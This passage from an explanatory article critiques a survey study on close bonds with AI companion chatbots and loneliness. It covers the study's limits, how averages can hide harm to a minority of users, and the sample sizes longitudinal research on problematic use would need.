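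The people with the closest bonds were the least lonely, although the difference was statistically significant only compared with the objectified-utilitarian and neutral-utilitarian groups. Weekly hours of use did not significantly predict loneliness. The bonded group also gave the AI the highest ratings for usefulness, so practical and emotional use went together. They did not generally believe it had feelings, since their average on that question was just below the midpoint.

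Because this was a single survey, it can't show that close bonds with AI reduce loneliness. People who already have good friends may find it easier to enjoy a chatbot without worrying about it. The loneliness questions also did not specify human company, so someone who lives alone and talks to a chatbot all evening could truthfully say that she doesn't lack companionship. The bonded group had only about 30 people, and the profiles together explained just 4% of the variation in loneliness.

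The profiles explained much more of the variation in closeness and care (34%), but partly because the measures overlap. The questions were about how interacting with the AI affected people's sense of closeness, and the researchers had already used how in tune people felt with the AI to sort them into profiles.

In follow-up studies, as in trials, an average can hide harm to a minority. Suppose 90 of 100 users are like Helen, and their wellbeing rises by 0.1 standard deviations over a year. The other ten are like Colin, and theirs falls by 0.9. The average change is (90 × 0.1 − 10 × 0.9) / 100, which is zero. A study that reported only this average would miss the small benefit to most users and the serious harm to a few. An average decline could be just as misleading if most users were unaffected.

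Sahandi and Banks cannot show that this is happening, because they measured each person only once. Their five profiles may also differ only in degree, since they interpret the profiles as points along a continuum and one of their statistical criteria favoured six groups. The more serious omission for research on problematic use is that none of the five measures covered loss of control or damage to the rest of a person's life, so Ruth, Helen and Colin might all have landed in the intimate-casual group. An earlier study that Sahandi and Banks list took account of problematic use and loneliness when it grouped companion users, and its seven types included "Fulfilled Dependent" and "Lonely Light".

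To find out what happens to people like Colin, researchers would have to survey the same participants at least three times, measure use, control and wellbeing each time, and analyse those with serious problems separately. They would also need a large sample. If 6% of participants scored above the midpoint for problematic use, as in the study by Suh and colleagues, researchers would need about 1,600 people at the final survey to have 100 such cases. If only 37% came back, as on Character.AI, they would have to start with about 4,400.
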